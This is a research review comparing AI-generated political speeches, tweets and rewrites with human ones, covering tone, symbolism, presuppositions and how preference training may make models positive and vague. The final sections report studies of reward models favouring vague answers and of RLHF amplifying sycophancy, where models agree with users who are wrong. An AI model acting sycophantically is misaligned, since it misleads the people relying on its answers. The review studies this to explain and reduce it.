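In *Could generative AI become a ghostwriter for the US president?*, published in September 2025, Savoy found the same tendencies in DeepSeek-v3, though its addresses came closest to the real ones. This suggests that the tendencies are not peculiar to one company and that their strength varies between models. DeepSeek-v3 was not necessarily the least optimistic of the three, however, because its overall closeness could come from vocabulary or sentence length as much as from tone.

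### Does length explain the difference?

In the six-president study, the generated speeches average about 500 words for GPT-3.5 and 650 for GPT-4o. Savoy reports averages of roughly 4,000 to 6,500 words for the presidents' own addresses, but dividing his word totals by the number of addresses gives 4,600 to 8,500. His limit of 32,768 tokens was far too high to have cut the generated speeches short.

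The difference in length matters because every address begins and ends with ceremony. In the four-president study, Savoy quotes a greeting and a closing blessing that GPT-3.5 wrote for Bush's 2001 address. Together they come to 41 words, about 8 per cent of a 500-word speech but less than 1 per cent of a typical real one. If three of those words ("Americans", "Union" and "America") are on the Symbolism list, they would add 0.6 percentage points to the short speech's score and about 0.05 to the long one's. The gap in symbolism between GPT-3.5 and the presidents is 1.5 points, so the greeting and blessing alone could account for more than a third of it.

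The earlier results for GPT-3.5 fit this explanation. Its speeches in the four-president study were more than twice as long, and their symbolism score was 4.40 per cent, compared with 5.24 per cent for the shorter ones. The presidents' own symbolism scores are identical in the two studies, so the figures should be comparable. But the prompts also changed. Savoy added real addresses to them, and these are full of national symbols, so either the shorter length or the new prompts could have raised the score.

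The higher rate of symbolic words has been shown only for short generated addresses, and it may shrink in longer ones. A researcher could easily test this by cutting the greetings and blessings from both sets of speeches, or by asking a model to write one section at a time until its address was as long as the president's.

Length explains the gap in positive words much less well. That gap is 3 percentage points, or about 15 words in a 500-word speech, and a "thank you" and two uses of "bless" would account for only three of them.

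The word "challenge" may also explain part of the gap. LIWC counts words beginning with "challeng" as positive, and Savoy notes that many of GPT-3.5's positive words in the four-president study were of this kind. But "the challenge of rising prices" is a polite way to mention a problem. Models do seem to use the word often. *ChatGPT as speechwriter for the French presidents* (Labbé, Labbé and Savoy, 2024) compared generated and real New Year's Eve addresses and found that "défi" ("challenge") was ChatGPT's second most common noun, at 4.1 uses per thousand words, compared with 0.5 for the presidents. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o used "challenge" as often in English, it would make up about 0.4 per cent of their words. That is worth correcting for, but most of the 3-point gap would remain.

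The percentages of positive words should not be compared across studies. Reagan's share is 3.47 per cent in the four-president study and 4.86 per cent in the six-president one, although both use the same seven addresses. Bush's share of negative words at least doubled between the two. Savoy counted punctuation marks as words in the first study and left them out in the second, but this explains only part of the change. He may also have used a different version of LIWC's word lists. Comparisons within each study are safer, because he applied the same lists to the model and the presidents.

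### Ten drafts of the same speech

The 370 drafts per model come from only 37 prompts, so they contain much less independent information than their number suggests.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this situation. If $n$ observations come in groups of $m$, and observations in the same group have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

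independent ones. Savoy does not report how strongly the drafts correlate. If $\rho$ were 0.8, which is plausible at such a low temperature, 370 drafts would be worth about 45, and the true margin of error would be nearly three times the one that an ordinary test assumes.

That casts doubt on small differences between the two models, such as Tone scores of 96.8 and 98.3, but hardly affects the much larger gap in positive words between the models and the presidents.

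Another weakness, which more drafts would not fix, is that all 740 follow the same kind of prompt. A user who asked for "a frank address about what has gone wrong this year" might get something much gloomier. Nobody has tried this with State of the Union addresses on a comparable scale, and it may be awkward to do with OpenAI's models, since the company warned Savoy to stop generating political speeches immediately and threatened further action after three days.

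### Wars and crises

Real addresses could be gloomier because presidents have to respond to events, which has little to do with style. Events can change a president's language quickly. Trump used the word "great" 41 times in the State of the Union address on February 24th, 2026, according to Storybench's *From Words to War*. Four days later he announced military action, and the language of his official speeches changed markedly.

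In the four-president study, GPT-3.5's positive tone might have been partly due to a lack of information about the events each address responded to. That can't explain the tone in the six-president study, where each prompt contained the real address. Even with George W. Bush's own speeches in the prompts, the models used only a third to a half as many negative words as he did across his presidency.

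Clinton governed in calmer times, during a long economic boom, and had the lowest share of negative words of the six, at 1.62 per cent. Yet his share of positive words was only 4.20 per cent, far below either model's. Wars and crises explain why Bush sounds different from Clinton, but not the gap between Clinton and the models.

Savoy averages each model's scores over all six presidents, so his tables don't show whether the addresses generated for Bush were gloomier than those generated for Clinton. The models may add a fairly constant amount of optimism to the tone of the real addresses, or they may produce much the same tone whatever the mood of the original, which would be a more serious fault in a ghostwriter.

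Labbé and colleagues did not score the tone of the French addresses, but the word choices give a hint of it. ChatGPT was given each president's real address as an example, and it did not avoid bad news. It used "crise" ("crisis") 50 per cent more often than the presidents and "difficile" ("difficult") 73 per cent more often. It also used "meilleur" ("better" or "best") more than twice as often, and where presidents had written "our soldiers" it wrote "our valiant soldiers". This suggests that ChatGPT mentions the crisis and then moves quickly to how the nation will overcome it. The counts are small, however, because the generated French texts total fewer than 17,000 words.

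Tone depends on the occasion as well as the news. Savoy's study of televised debates gives Reagan a Tone of 47 and Trump 32, while their State of the Union addresses score 79 and 62. Both men therefore scored about 30 points higher in their addresses than in debates, a difference as large as the gap between the presidents' average and the models. A State of the Union address invites a cheerful tone, and the models were asked to write one, so their scores do not show how they would write a debate answer or an attack on an opponent.

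### Were the speeches more abstract?

The abstract of the six-president study lists "symbolic" and "abstract" terms separately as things GPT favours, but gives the same example, "freedom", for both. Savoy's evidence that GPT favours abstract terms is its high score on DICTION's Symbolism list, whose words he describes as abstract.

The Politics and Symbolism lists are more naturally read as stock political vocabulary, which GPT-4o used a lot of, than as measures of concrete and abstract language. He counts the words on the Politics list as concrete and those on the Symbolism list as abstract, so by his standard GPT-4o's speeches were both more concrete and more abstract than the presidents'. Their politics score was 1.7 percentage points higher and their symbolism score 1.6 points higher. By the same standard, OpenAI's newer model was more concrete than its older one, because the politics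 score rose from 3.9 to 5.4 per cent while the symbolism score hardly changed.

Still, the claim may well be right. "Commitment" and "resilience" are abstract words, and both were characteristic of GPT-3.5, which also used few proper names. Labbé and colleagues found that the only proper names in ChatGPT's French addresses came from the originals. But most of this evidence concerns GPT-3.5 and an early-2020s ChatGPT, and the evidence on characteristic words comes from prompts that contained few facts about the year in question. A human ghostwriter who knew as little might also have used words like "commitment".

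Counting the numbers in a speech would not show how concrete it is either. ChatGPT used 36 per cent more numbers than the French presidents, mainly because it kept repeating the year.

### Writing in the style of a named president

Each prompt asked for a speech by a particular president. The topics of the drafts varied much more between presidents than the style did. The drafts for Obama discussed health care and rural broadband, and those for Bush discussed terrorism.

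Intertextual distance measures how much the whole vocabularies of two sets of texts differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the four-president study, Savoy split the speeches by term of office. Obama's first-term addresses were 0.18 from his second-term ones, and for the other three presidents, the distance between terms was 0.19 to 0.21. The speeches that GPT-3.5 wrote as Obama were 0.33 from his real ones. They were closer to the speeches it wrote as other presidents than to his.

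Savoy displays the distances as a tree, with each text at the end of a branch and the length of the path between two texts roughly matching the distance between them. In the four-president tree, the speeches GPT-3.5 wrote for Bush's first term oddly fell between those it wrote for Reagan's two terms, which shows how much the example in the prompt mattered. Savoy explains that the example for Bush's first term predated the September 11th attacks, so it was about taxes, the economy and defence, much like Reagan's speeches.

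The tree for the six-president study has 18 texts, three for each president: the real addresses, the GPT-3.5 drafts and the GPT-4o drafts. The texts form three clusters, one for the real presidents and one for each model, so a generated speech's vocabulary depends more on which model wrote it than on which president it imitates. The two models' clusters are closer to each other than to the real presidents, and the real presidents differ more from one another than either model's imitations do.

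Within GPT-4o's cluster, the imitations of Reagan, Bush and Trump form one group and those of Clinton, Obama and Biden another. GPT-4o may have learned how Republicans and Democrats talk, but a list of topics that includes "small government" and "free market" would by itself make a speech's vocabulary more Republican. To isolate the effect of the president's name, Savoy would have needed to change only the name and keep the topics and the example the same.

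The French study reached nearly the opposite conclusion about imitation. Labbé and colleagues had ChatGPT write versions of 20 New Year's Eve addresses by Jacques Chirac, Nicolas Sarkozy, François Hollande and Emmanuel Macron, giving it the real address as a model each time. They concluded that ChatGPT imitated well and that intertextual distance could no longer pick out its texts.

Length may explain why the French imitations succeeded. The real French addresses average about 1,500 words and ChatGPT's versions about 800, so the model had far less to leave out than when it condensed 6,000 words to 500. A New Year's greeting is also a simpler and more formulaic speech. In addition, the French team merged each president's texts before measuring distances, because the method is unreliable below 1,000 words and more than half of the generated addresses were shorter than that. Supplying the original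 cannot explain the French result, because the prompts in the six-president study also contained the real addresses.

ChatGPT's French speeches were close to the real ones by this measure but still showed the habits that Savoy had found in English. ChatGPT used "nous" ("we") 51 per cent more often than the French presidents, "nation" 74 per cent more often and "république" 91 per cent more often. Its sentences were almost the same length on average but varied much less, with few very short or very long ones. A small distance in overall vocabulary is therefore poor evidence that a model has reproduced a politician's tone, because the speech can still refer to national symbols more often than the politician does.

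## Generated tweets, parliamentary speeches and arguments compared with human ones

Politicians often use tweets and rally speeches to attack opponents, so these are a harder test of whether language models write cheerfully than State of the Union addresses are. GPT-4o's imitation tweets were still much more positive than real ones, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote tweets in Donald Trump's style that were more negative than his own. Users can also get a model to criticize instead of praise by changing what they ask for.

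### Imitations of Trump's and Obama's tweets

Between December 2024 and March 2025, Alsadhan had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write 3,000 tweets as Trump and 3,000 as Barack Obama. The prompts gave the politician's name and a policy topic but no examples. The table compares these tweets with 3,000 real ones by each man. The spread is the number of Tone points covered by the middle half of the tweets.

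| Writer | Obama: median Tone | Obama: spread | Trump: median Tone | Trump: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The politician | 20.2 | 76.5 | 20.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 96.7 | 26.6 | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.7 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.4 | 44.4 | 33.5 | 45.0 |

All three models made Obama sound far more positive than he was. GPT-4o also made Trump sound far more positive than he was, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so to a lesser degree, and Gemini 1.5 Pro made him sound less positive than he was.

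Alsadhan nevertheless reports a consistent positivity bias across the whole study, which also covers imitations of poems by Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth. The figures support this only for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored higher than all four original authors. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher than Obama but lower than Trump and Whitman, and its difference from Wordsworth was not statistically significant. Alsadhan also claims that generated texts always had higher Analytic scores, but five of the six sets of imitation tweets scored lower than the real ones.

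The models also exaggerated the difference between Obama and Trump. The two men's real tweets have the same median and a similar spread, but every model made Obama's tweets more positive than Trump's, by 21 points for GPT-4o, 45 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models seem to have relied on each man's reputation, since the prompts gave them little else to go on. In the addresses from Savoy's study, where the prompts were much more detailed, the president's name had little effect on style.

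Differences in topic may explain part of the gap between the models' tweets and the politicians' tweets. Alsadhan limited the generated tweets to economics and health care but doesn't describe a similar filter for the real ones. If Trump's real tweets about health care were angrier than his tweets in general, Gemini 1.5 Pro's imitations may have been more accurate than they appear in the table.

Even a very large difference in median Tone doesn't make individual tweets easy to identify. GPT-4o's Obama tweets had the highest median Tone of all, yet Alsadhan's XGBoost classifier, which included Tone among its measurements, distinguished them from real ones with only 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 to 96 per cent for the other five sets. Many of Obama's real tweets are cheerful too. Given the spread in the table, at least a quarter of them must have a Tone of 77 or more.

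### What a Tone of 20 means

Trump's and Obama's identical median, 20.23, is the score that the LIWC-22 version of the program gives to a text with no emotional words. pyliwc's *How to use*, a guide to a package for running LIWC from Python, shows the output for the sentence "This is an example string". LIWC finds no positive or negative words in it and gives it a Tone of 20.23. A second neutral sentence in the documentation gets the same score.

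The typical real tweet by either man therefore contained no words that LIWC counts as positive or negative, or a balance of the two. A score of 20 is about 0.8 standard deviations below average, but it doesn't necessarily mean a tweet is gloomy. Ordinary texts presumably contain more positive words than negative ones, so a text with neither scores below average.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's version of Trump had a Tone score of 33.5, which is mildly positive if 20.23 is neutral, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's scored 3.2, which is negative. But LIWC can also score an uplifting sentence that low. In pyliwc's *Text Analysis of U.S. Presidents’ Inaugural Addresses*, LIWC-22 gives a Tone of 1, the lowest possible score, to a 19-word sentence from Obama's 2009 inaugural address, which says that Americans have "chosen hope over fear, unity of purpose over conflict and discord". The same sentence scores 25.77 with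 the program's 2015 word lists, according to pyliwc's *Text Analysis using custom dictionaries*, because those lists include only one positive and one negative word from it.

A median Tone is therefore a poor summary of a set of tweets. The shares of each set that score above and below 20.23 would be more informative. The medians still show that more than half of GPT-4o's Obama tweets scored above 90, while at most half of the real ones scored above 20.23, so GPT-4o's Obama tweets really are worded more positively.

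### Assumptions in French and Italian speeches

Some of the most effective political wording carries little obvious emotion. "The council must stop neglecting the Mill Street bridge" assumes that the council has been neglecting the bridge, and even someone who answers "No, it mustn't" appears to accept this. Linguists call this a presupposition, meaning information that a speaker presents as already known and agreed. Presuppositions can frame an issue by defining a problem or assigning blame without argument.

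*ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) compared presuppositions in real and generated speeches. The researchers chose two speeches each by the French politicians Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen and the Italian politicians Elly Schlein and Giorgia Meloni, all about immigration or the European Union. In February 2024, they asked ChatGPT-4 to continue each speech for about 4,000 characters, given its first lines and details such as the politician's name, party and location. Two of the researchers then searched the 16 texts for presuppositions that could lead an audience to accept a questionable claim without noticing it, and agreed on 278.

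Relative to length, ChatGPT's speeches contained more of these presuppositions than the politicians'. Many came from change-of-state verbs, which describe a move from one condition to another and so presuppose the first. For example, Macron's call to "start building" a European power presupposes that nobody has started yet. The researchers counted six such verbs, including the French and Italian for "defend", "protect", "build" and "reinforce", but only where they carried this kind of presupposition.

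| Politician | ChatGPT's version | Real speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Le Pen | 11 | 2 |
| Macron | 13 | 10 |
| Meloni | 10 | 4 |
| Schlein | 17 | 2 |
| Total | 51 | 18 |

The real texts are nearly 50% longer than ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT used these verbs about four times as often for the same amount of text. The paper gives its rates per thousand words, but they match its character counts. The ratio may be somewhat too high because the researchers picked common verbs from the same collection of texts, which would favour verbs that ChatGPT repeated a lot.

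ChatGPT also used the verbs formulaically, keeping the sentence much the same and changing the adjectives to suit the politician. As Le Pen, it wrote of building a Europe that listens to its peoples. As Macron, it wrote of building a France and a Europe that were "stronger, more welcoming, and more united", and as Schlein, an Italy and a Europe that were fairer, more humane and stronger. In the real speeches, the verb "defend" took a much wider range of objects.

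Politicians used presuppositions to criticise more often than ChatGPT did. Schlein's phrase "your inhuman decree" assumes that the decree is inhuman, and Le Pen's "UE.RSS" merges the French initials of the European Union with those of the Soviet Union. Both are definite descriptions, phrases that treat the thing they describe as existing. The politicians' texts contained 77 definite descriptions with questionable presuppositions and ChatGPT's contained 33, though the gap is smaller once text length is taken into account. ChatGPT mostly used presuppositions to take a position on an issue, but it could also use them to criticise. Writing as Le Pen, it referred to "the continuation of an immigration policy that is out of control".

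A Tone score would not capture most of this. "We must fund our hospital" and "We must defend our hospital" could easily get the same score, but only the second implies that somebody is attacking the hospital. A generated speech can therefore sound constructive while implying throughout that the nation is under threat.

With only 16 texts, and one generated version of each speech, the exact ratios are uncertain. The purpose of a presupposition is also hard to judge. For Macron's and Schlein's real speeches, the two annotators agreed about purpose at a level of only 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed the disputed cases and dropped any they couldn't settle, which may have removed the most ambiguous examples. The main result is more credible because the team had already found the same preferences in GPT-3.5, but both models come from OpenAI.

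### Speeches for the British Parliament

The largest collection of generated political speeches does not yet show how their tone compares with that of human speeches. For *ParliaBench*, Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025) assembled 447,778 UK parliamentary speeches from 2015 to 2022 and used them to further train five small models that anyone can download and adapt, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2 7B. They had each model write speeches before and after this training, and evaluated 27,560 of the generated speeches.

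They wanted to know whether a speech sounded like the right party. A computer can turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Koniaris and colleagues averaged the embeddings of real speeches from each part of the political spectrum and found which average a generated speech was closest to. Its score was

$$\text{PSA} = s \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\Delta}{12}\right),$$

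where $s$ is the speech's similarity to the closest average and $\Delta$ is the distance between that political position and the one the prompt asked for, on a scale from −6 (far left) to +6 (far right). Suppose the prompt asks for a centrist speech (0) but the result is closest to the far right (+6), with a similarity of 0.6. The score is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3.

The extra training raised this score for all five models but had mixed effects on authenticity, which a separate language model rated out of ten. The average authenticity rating rose from 3.0 to 6.1 for Yi 6B but fell from 6.6 to 5.7 for Qwen2 7B. No people rated the speeches, so it is unclear whether a British listener would have agreed with these ratings.

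None of the study's 14 measures shows whether a speech is positive or negative. The closest is a rating of whether its tone suits political speech, and a furious attack on a minister may suit the House of Commons. The spectrum score may also reward vagueness, because a speech made up of stock phrases could be closer to the average than one about a cracked bridge in a particular town.

Koniaris and colleagues have published both the real and the generated speeches, so running LIWC on them would show whether the models were more positive than British politicians. Comparing the speeches generated before and after the extra training would also show whether learning from real debates, including their hostility, makes a model's speeches less positive.

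### Instructions that reverse the tone

The prompts in all these studies named a politician, party or topic but let the model choose its tone. A user can also ask for praise or criticism. In *The Impact of the Generative Artificial Intelligence Application “ChatGPT”*, Petukhov, Kaminchenko and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 20 statements about Trump and the same 20 about Kamala Harris in July and August 2024. One was that the candidate's economic policy would be effective, and another was that it would be ineffective. Finally, they asked which of the two would make the better president. The 41 answers averaged 85 words.

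ChatGPT generally wrote in support of the statement in the prompt, and a single word there was enough to override any positive tendency the model had. When the prompt called Harris's economic policy effective, ChatGPT wrote that she would protect workers' rights and invest in clean energy. When the prompt called it ineffective, ChatGPT wrote that her policies could slow growth and harm businesses. It wrote that Trump's foreign policy would strengthen the American economy or, with the opposite prompt, endanger national security.

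The effect differed somewhat between the candidates. Texts about Trump presented him as an effective politician in 13 cases and an ineffective one in 17, and some did both. Texts about Harris presented her as effective in 14 cases and ineffective in 9. The difference in criticism is large enough to deserve a follow-up, but Petukhov and colleagues generated only one text per prompt, and a second run might have produced different counts. They also had no human texts for comparison. Although they set out to find symbolic elements, they counted phrases that presented a candidate as effective or ineffective, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT mentioned the nation and its ideals.

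Training can make models write hostile messages even if the user doesn't ask for them. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to write campaign messages that would win over simulated voters. Before training, one message called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution" without saying who threatened it. After training, the messages accused the radical progressive left of assaulting the Constitution.

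These messages keep the national symbol but name an enemy instead of giving a vague compliment. A message can therefore become more hostile without becoming less symbolic. These are chosen examples, so they show that this can happen but not how common it is.

### Rewriting an existing argument

A campaign may use a model to polish an existing draft, which leaves the model much less freedom. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had several open models improve student essays and short argumentative texts, and analysed a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in most detail. That model often merged sentences but rarely added or deleted whole ones, so most of the original content remained.

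The models made the English texts slightly less positive on average. Llama 3.1's average fell from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Huber and Niklaus also calculated the change in each text as a percentage of its original score:

$$\text{shift} = 100 \times \frac{P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}}}{|P_{\text{old}}|}.$$

By this measure, 46 per cent of Llama 3.1's rewrites became at least 20 per cent more negative and 27 per cent became at least 20 per cent more positive. The average shift, however, was +629 per cent, which seems to contradict the fall in the average score. This happens because the formula divides by numbers that may be close to zero. A text that goes from 0.001 to 0.051 has a shift of +5,000 per cent, while one that goes from 0.10 to 0.05 has a shift of −50 per cent, although both scores changed by 0.05. The median shift, −15 per cent, is a much better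 guide.

Huber and Niklaus concluded that the models had no positivity bias in this task and tended to make texts more neutral. The German results complicate this conclusion, because the models made the short argumentative texts less positive in English but much more positive in German. The models may write differently in German, but the researchers also used a different kind of sentiment score for German, so the scoring program may explain the difference.

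*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that revision increased positive language more than negative language, so the evidence on rewriting is mixed. The two studies used different models, texts and ways of measuring emotion. Neither found a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o's imitation of Obama and Obama's own words, which may be because a model can't easily turn an argument against a policy into praise when it has to preserve that argument.

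### Which tendencies carry over

Language models often write positively when the prompt leaves the tone open, and not only about politics. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that conversations between models were more positive than two collections of human chat. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared people's answers with those of models playing similar people. Scored with a dictionary that rates words for happiness from 1 to 9, the models' answers averaged 5.99 and the real respondents' averaged 5.60. But a name alone can reverse the tendency, as with Gemini 1.5 Pro's version of Trump, and so can an explicit instruction, as in the ChatGPT texts about Harris and Trump.

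Similarly, the models tend not to assign blame by default. This tendency appears in GPT-3.5's State of the Union addresses and ChatGPT-4's French and Italian speeches, and it weakens under the same conditions. A campaign can probably get an attack on an opponent by asking for one, unless the AI company's rules prevent it.

Generated text is more repetitive than human text, and this is the most consistent finding so far across models and genres. Trump's 3,000 real tweets contain about 5,100 different words, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's 3,000 imitations contain about 630, even though they are slightly longer in total. All the other sets of imitation tweets also have a much smaller vocabulary than the originals. This fits with the recurring phrases in the French and Italian speeches and the tight clusters in Savoy's trees. Some of the repetition comes from the study's design, since a person who had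 to write 3,000 tweets about economics and health care would also repeat themselves.

It is much less clear whether models also prefer symbolic and abstract words outside formal addresses. Alsadhan didn't measure either kind of word, and Garassino and colleagues studied presuppositions instead. Phrases such as "a stronger Europe" and "defender of our Constitution" suggest that they might, but none of these researchers counted how often models and politicians use such phrases.

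The comparisons with real politicians' tweets and speeches all used models released by 2024, so they may not describe current ones. In the study of chat, for example, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that reasons through a problem before answering, came closest to the human mix of positive and negative messages. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* suggests that this kind of reasoning may make a model's emotional tone more human. One model's chat is weak evidence for this, and o3 may write a campaign speech quite differently.

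## Why training might make models write positively and vaguely

Preference training is the leading explanation for the positive tone of generated speeches. Positive answers score higher in the kind of ratings developers use for this training, and several reward models (programs that learn to predict raters' choices) give higher scores to vague answers. But this evidence does not show that preference training makes political speeches more cheerful, and other causes may contribute. Human writing is already full of positive words, safety rules may discourage attacks, and a short prompt may give a model nothing specific to write about.

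### Positive words in human writing

In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014), Dodds, Clark and colleagues took the most common words from 24 collections of text in ten languages, including books, tweets, song lyrics and film subtitles. They paid native speakers to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive), and gathered about five million ratings. In all 24 collections, the median word scored above the neutral 5.

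This helps to explain why generated speeches are positive, but not why they are more positive than real ones. Presidents use the same language, so a model that copied their style perfectly would write speeches as positive as theirs. Common words were also hardly more positive than rare ones, so a preference for common words would not make a model's writing much more positive.

Models can also pick up a skew in what people choose to write about. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* reports that professionals make up about 10 per cent of the world's workers but 52 per cent of the mentions of occupations in a large collection of books. When eight models invented characters for a conversation, between 27 and 62 per cent of the characters were professionals. Something similar may happen with speeches, because people quote and reprint a stirring passage about freedom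 far more often than a paragraph about bridge inspections.

A more direct way to judge the influence of human writing is to test a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B how it would feel to win or lose various sums, on a scale from −50 to +50. Its answers imply a rating of about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5, whereas people in an earlier study with the same task rated gains and losses about equally strongly. Eight of the nine models with further training also rated gains more strongly than losses, and the base model's gap was well within their range.

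Some positive skew therefore seems to exist before preference training. The evidence is preliminary, though, and it consists of numbers on a scale, which are very different from speeches. Contamination is also a risk. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that recent base models such as Llama may have learned partly from the output of other language models. If so, the base model could have picked up its positive skew from chatbots that had already had preference training.

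### How preference training changes the odds

Preference training can turn a mild taste among raters into a strong habit in a model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the mathematics. The reward model gives each answer a score, $r$. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}.$$

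A reward gap of 1 therefore means that raters choose the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time.

When developers tune the language model on these scores, they add a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer $y$ by an exponential of its reward:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{old}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

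Here $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The lower $\beta$ is, the more the rewards matter.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write a cheerful or a sober draft about the Mill Street bridge, and the cheerful draft's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula multiplies the odds of the cheerful draft by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50 to 88 per cent. Raters preferred the cheerful draft only 73 per cent of the time, so the model now produces it more often than they chose it. With $\beta = 0.2$, its probability would be 99 per cent. Real training only approximates this solution, but it should shift the odds in the same direction.

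The formula may also explain why instructions can reverse a model's tone. If the user asks for a grim speech and the cheerful draft starts with a probability of 1 per cent, the same reward gap raises that probability to only 7 per cent. In practice, the gap would probably also shrink or reverse, because raters tend to mark down answers that ignore the request.

Preference training may also explain some of the repetitiveness of generated text. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep answers diverse and stops the model from settling on a single high-scoring one. If the penalty is weak, ten drafts of the same speech are likely to resemble one another.

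### Do positive answers get higher ratings?

The formula makes speeches more cheerful only if cheerful answers earn higher rewards. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* looked for this pattern in two public datasets: PRISM, where people rated answers from 0 to 100, and UltraFeedback, where AI rated them from 0 to 10. The researchers treated answers above the midpoint of each scale as preferred and those below it as rejected, then scored the sentiment of about 650,000 answers with VADER, a program based on a list of rated words. The preferred answers were more positive on average in both datasets, with a larger gap in PRISM.

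This is the most direct evidence that preference training rewards positivity, but splitting the answers at the midpoint mixes answers to different questions. Questions about famine get gloomy answers. If models also tend to answer such questions badly, gloomy answers will have lower ratings even if nobody minds their tone. Refusals could have a similar effect, because "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is negatively worded and unhelpful. Comparing high-rated and low-rated answers to the same question would remove the first problem, and leaving out refusals would remove the second.

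In the same study's conversations, DeepSeek-Reasoner, like o3, was less positive than the six models not trained to reason, so reasoning may counteract the tendency to give pleasing answers. But the researchers acknowledge that their evidence on causes is correlational, and these two models differ from the others in many ways.

### Reward models and vague answers

The evidence on vagueness comes from an experiment on reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o answered 100 questions about research on language processing, rewrote each answer to mention more aspects of the topic in less detail, and then rewrote the vague version to make it specific again. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both. In one of their illustrations, a specific answer explains that exercise lowers the risk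 of diabetes by reducing visceral fat, while the vague version lists only general benefits, such as that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being".

Four reward models chose the vague answer about 61 per cent of the time on average. Three of the researchers judged the same pairs of answers, and the reward models disagreed with their majority verdict in more than half of the cases, which is worse than chance.

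The reward models learned from people's choices, so it is odd that their own choices differed so much. Across the study's five features, which included vagueness, length and jargon, the average correlation between a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues think the models amplified weak patterns in the training data. One possible reason the models favored vagueness is that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so raters have less to object to.

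Retraining the reward models with 1,000 extra examples that each marked a vague answer as worse reduced their preference for vagueness by 29.8 percentage points and their disagreement with the researchers by 22.7 points. This shows that the preference depends on the training data and that developers can reduce it.

These results are only limited evidence about political speeches. Research questions call for detail, whereas a politician may have good reasons to avoid a specific promise. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested which answers the reward models preferred, but not whether language models trained with them wrote more vaguely. An answer can also cover many topics thinly without using abstract words such as "freedom".

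In the same experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as judges and chose the answer that agreed more with the user about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. The reward models were closer to people. A developer who replaces human raters with a language model may therefore end up with a more agreeable chatbot.

### The mean-gap condition

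Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a reward model's preferences will change a language model's behaviour. They studied sycophancy, which in their paper means agreeing with a user who is wrong. For a given prompt, the original model might produce some answers that agree with the user's mistake and others that correct it. The mean gap is the difference between the average rewards of the two groups:

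$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{agrees}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{corrects}].$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, light preference training makes sycophancy more common. If it is negative, light training makes sycophancy rarer.

Heavier training can reverse the result, because the exponential in the preference-training formula gives much more weight to the few best answers. Suppose that cheerful and sober drafts start equally likely and every cheerful draft has a reward of 1. One in ten sober drafts is brilliant and has a reward of 3, while the rest have a reward of 0. Cheerful drafts therefore have the higher mean reward, 1 compared with 0.3. With very light training ($\beta = 5$), their share rises to 53 per cent. With heavier training ($\beta = 0.5$), it falls to 15 per cent because the brilliant sober drafts receive most of the probability.

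To measure the gap, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The gap was positive for about 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on prompts with a negative one, as the theory predicts.

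The condition applies to any trait that researchers can measure, including tone. To test tone, they would need cheerful and sober drafts for a range of political prompts, with each pair making the same case at the same length. Otherwise, a higher reward might reflect a better argument. The drafts should also resemble what the model would have written before preference training, because the averages depend on how likely the model was to write each draft at that stage. The sycophancy results show why this is worth measuring. Many researchers regard preference training as a cause of sycophancy, yet the reward models favoured correcting the user on most prompts.

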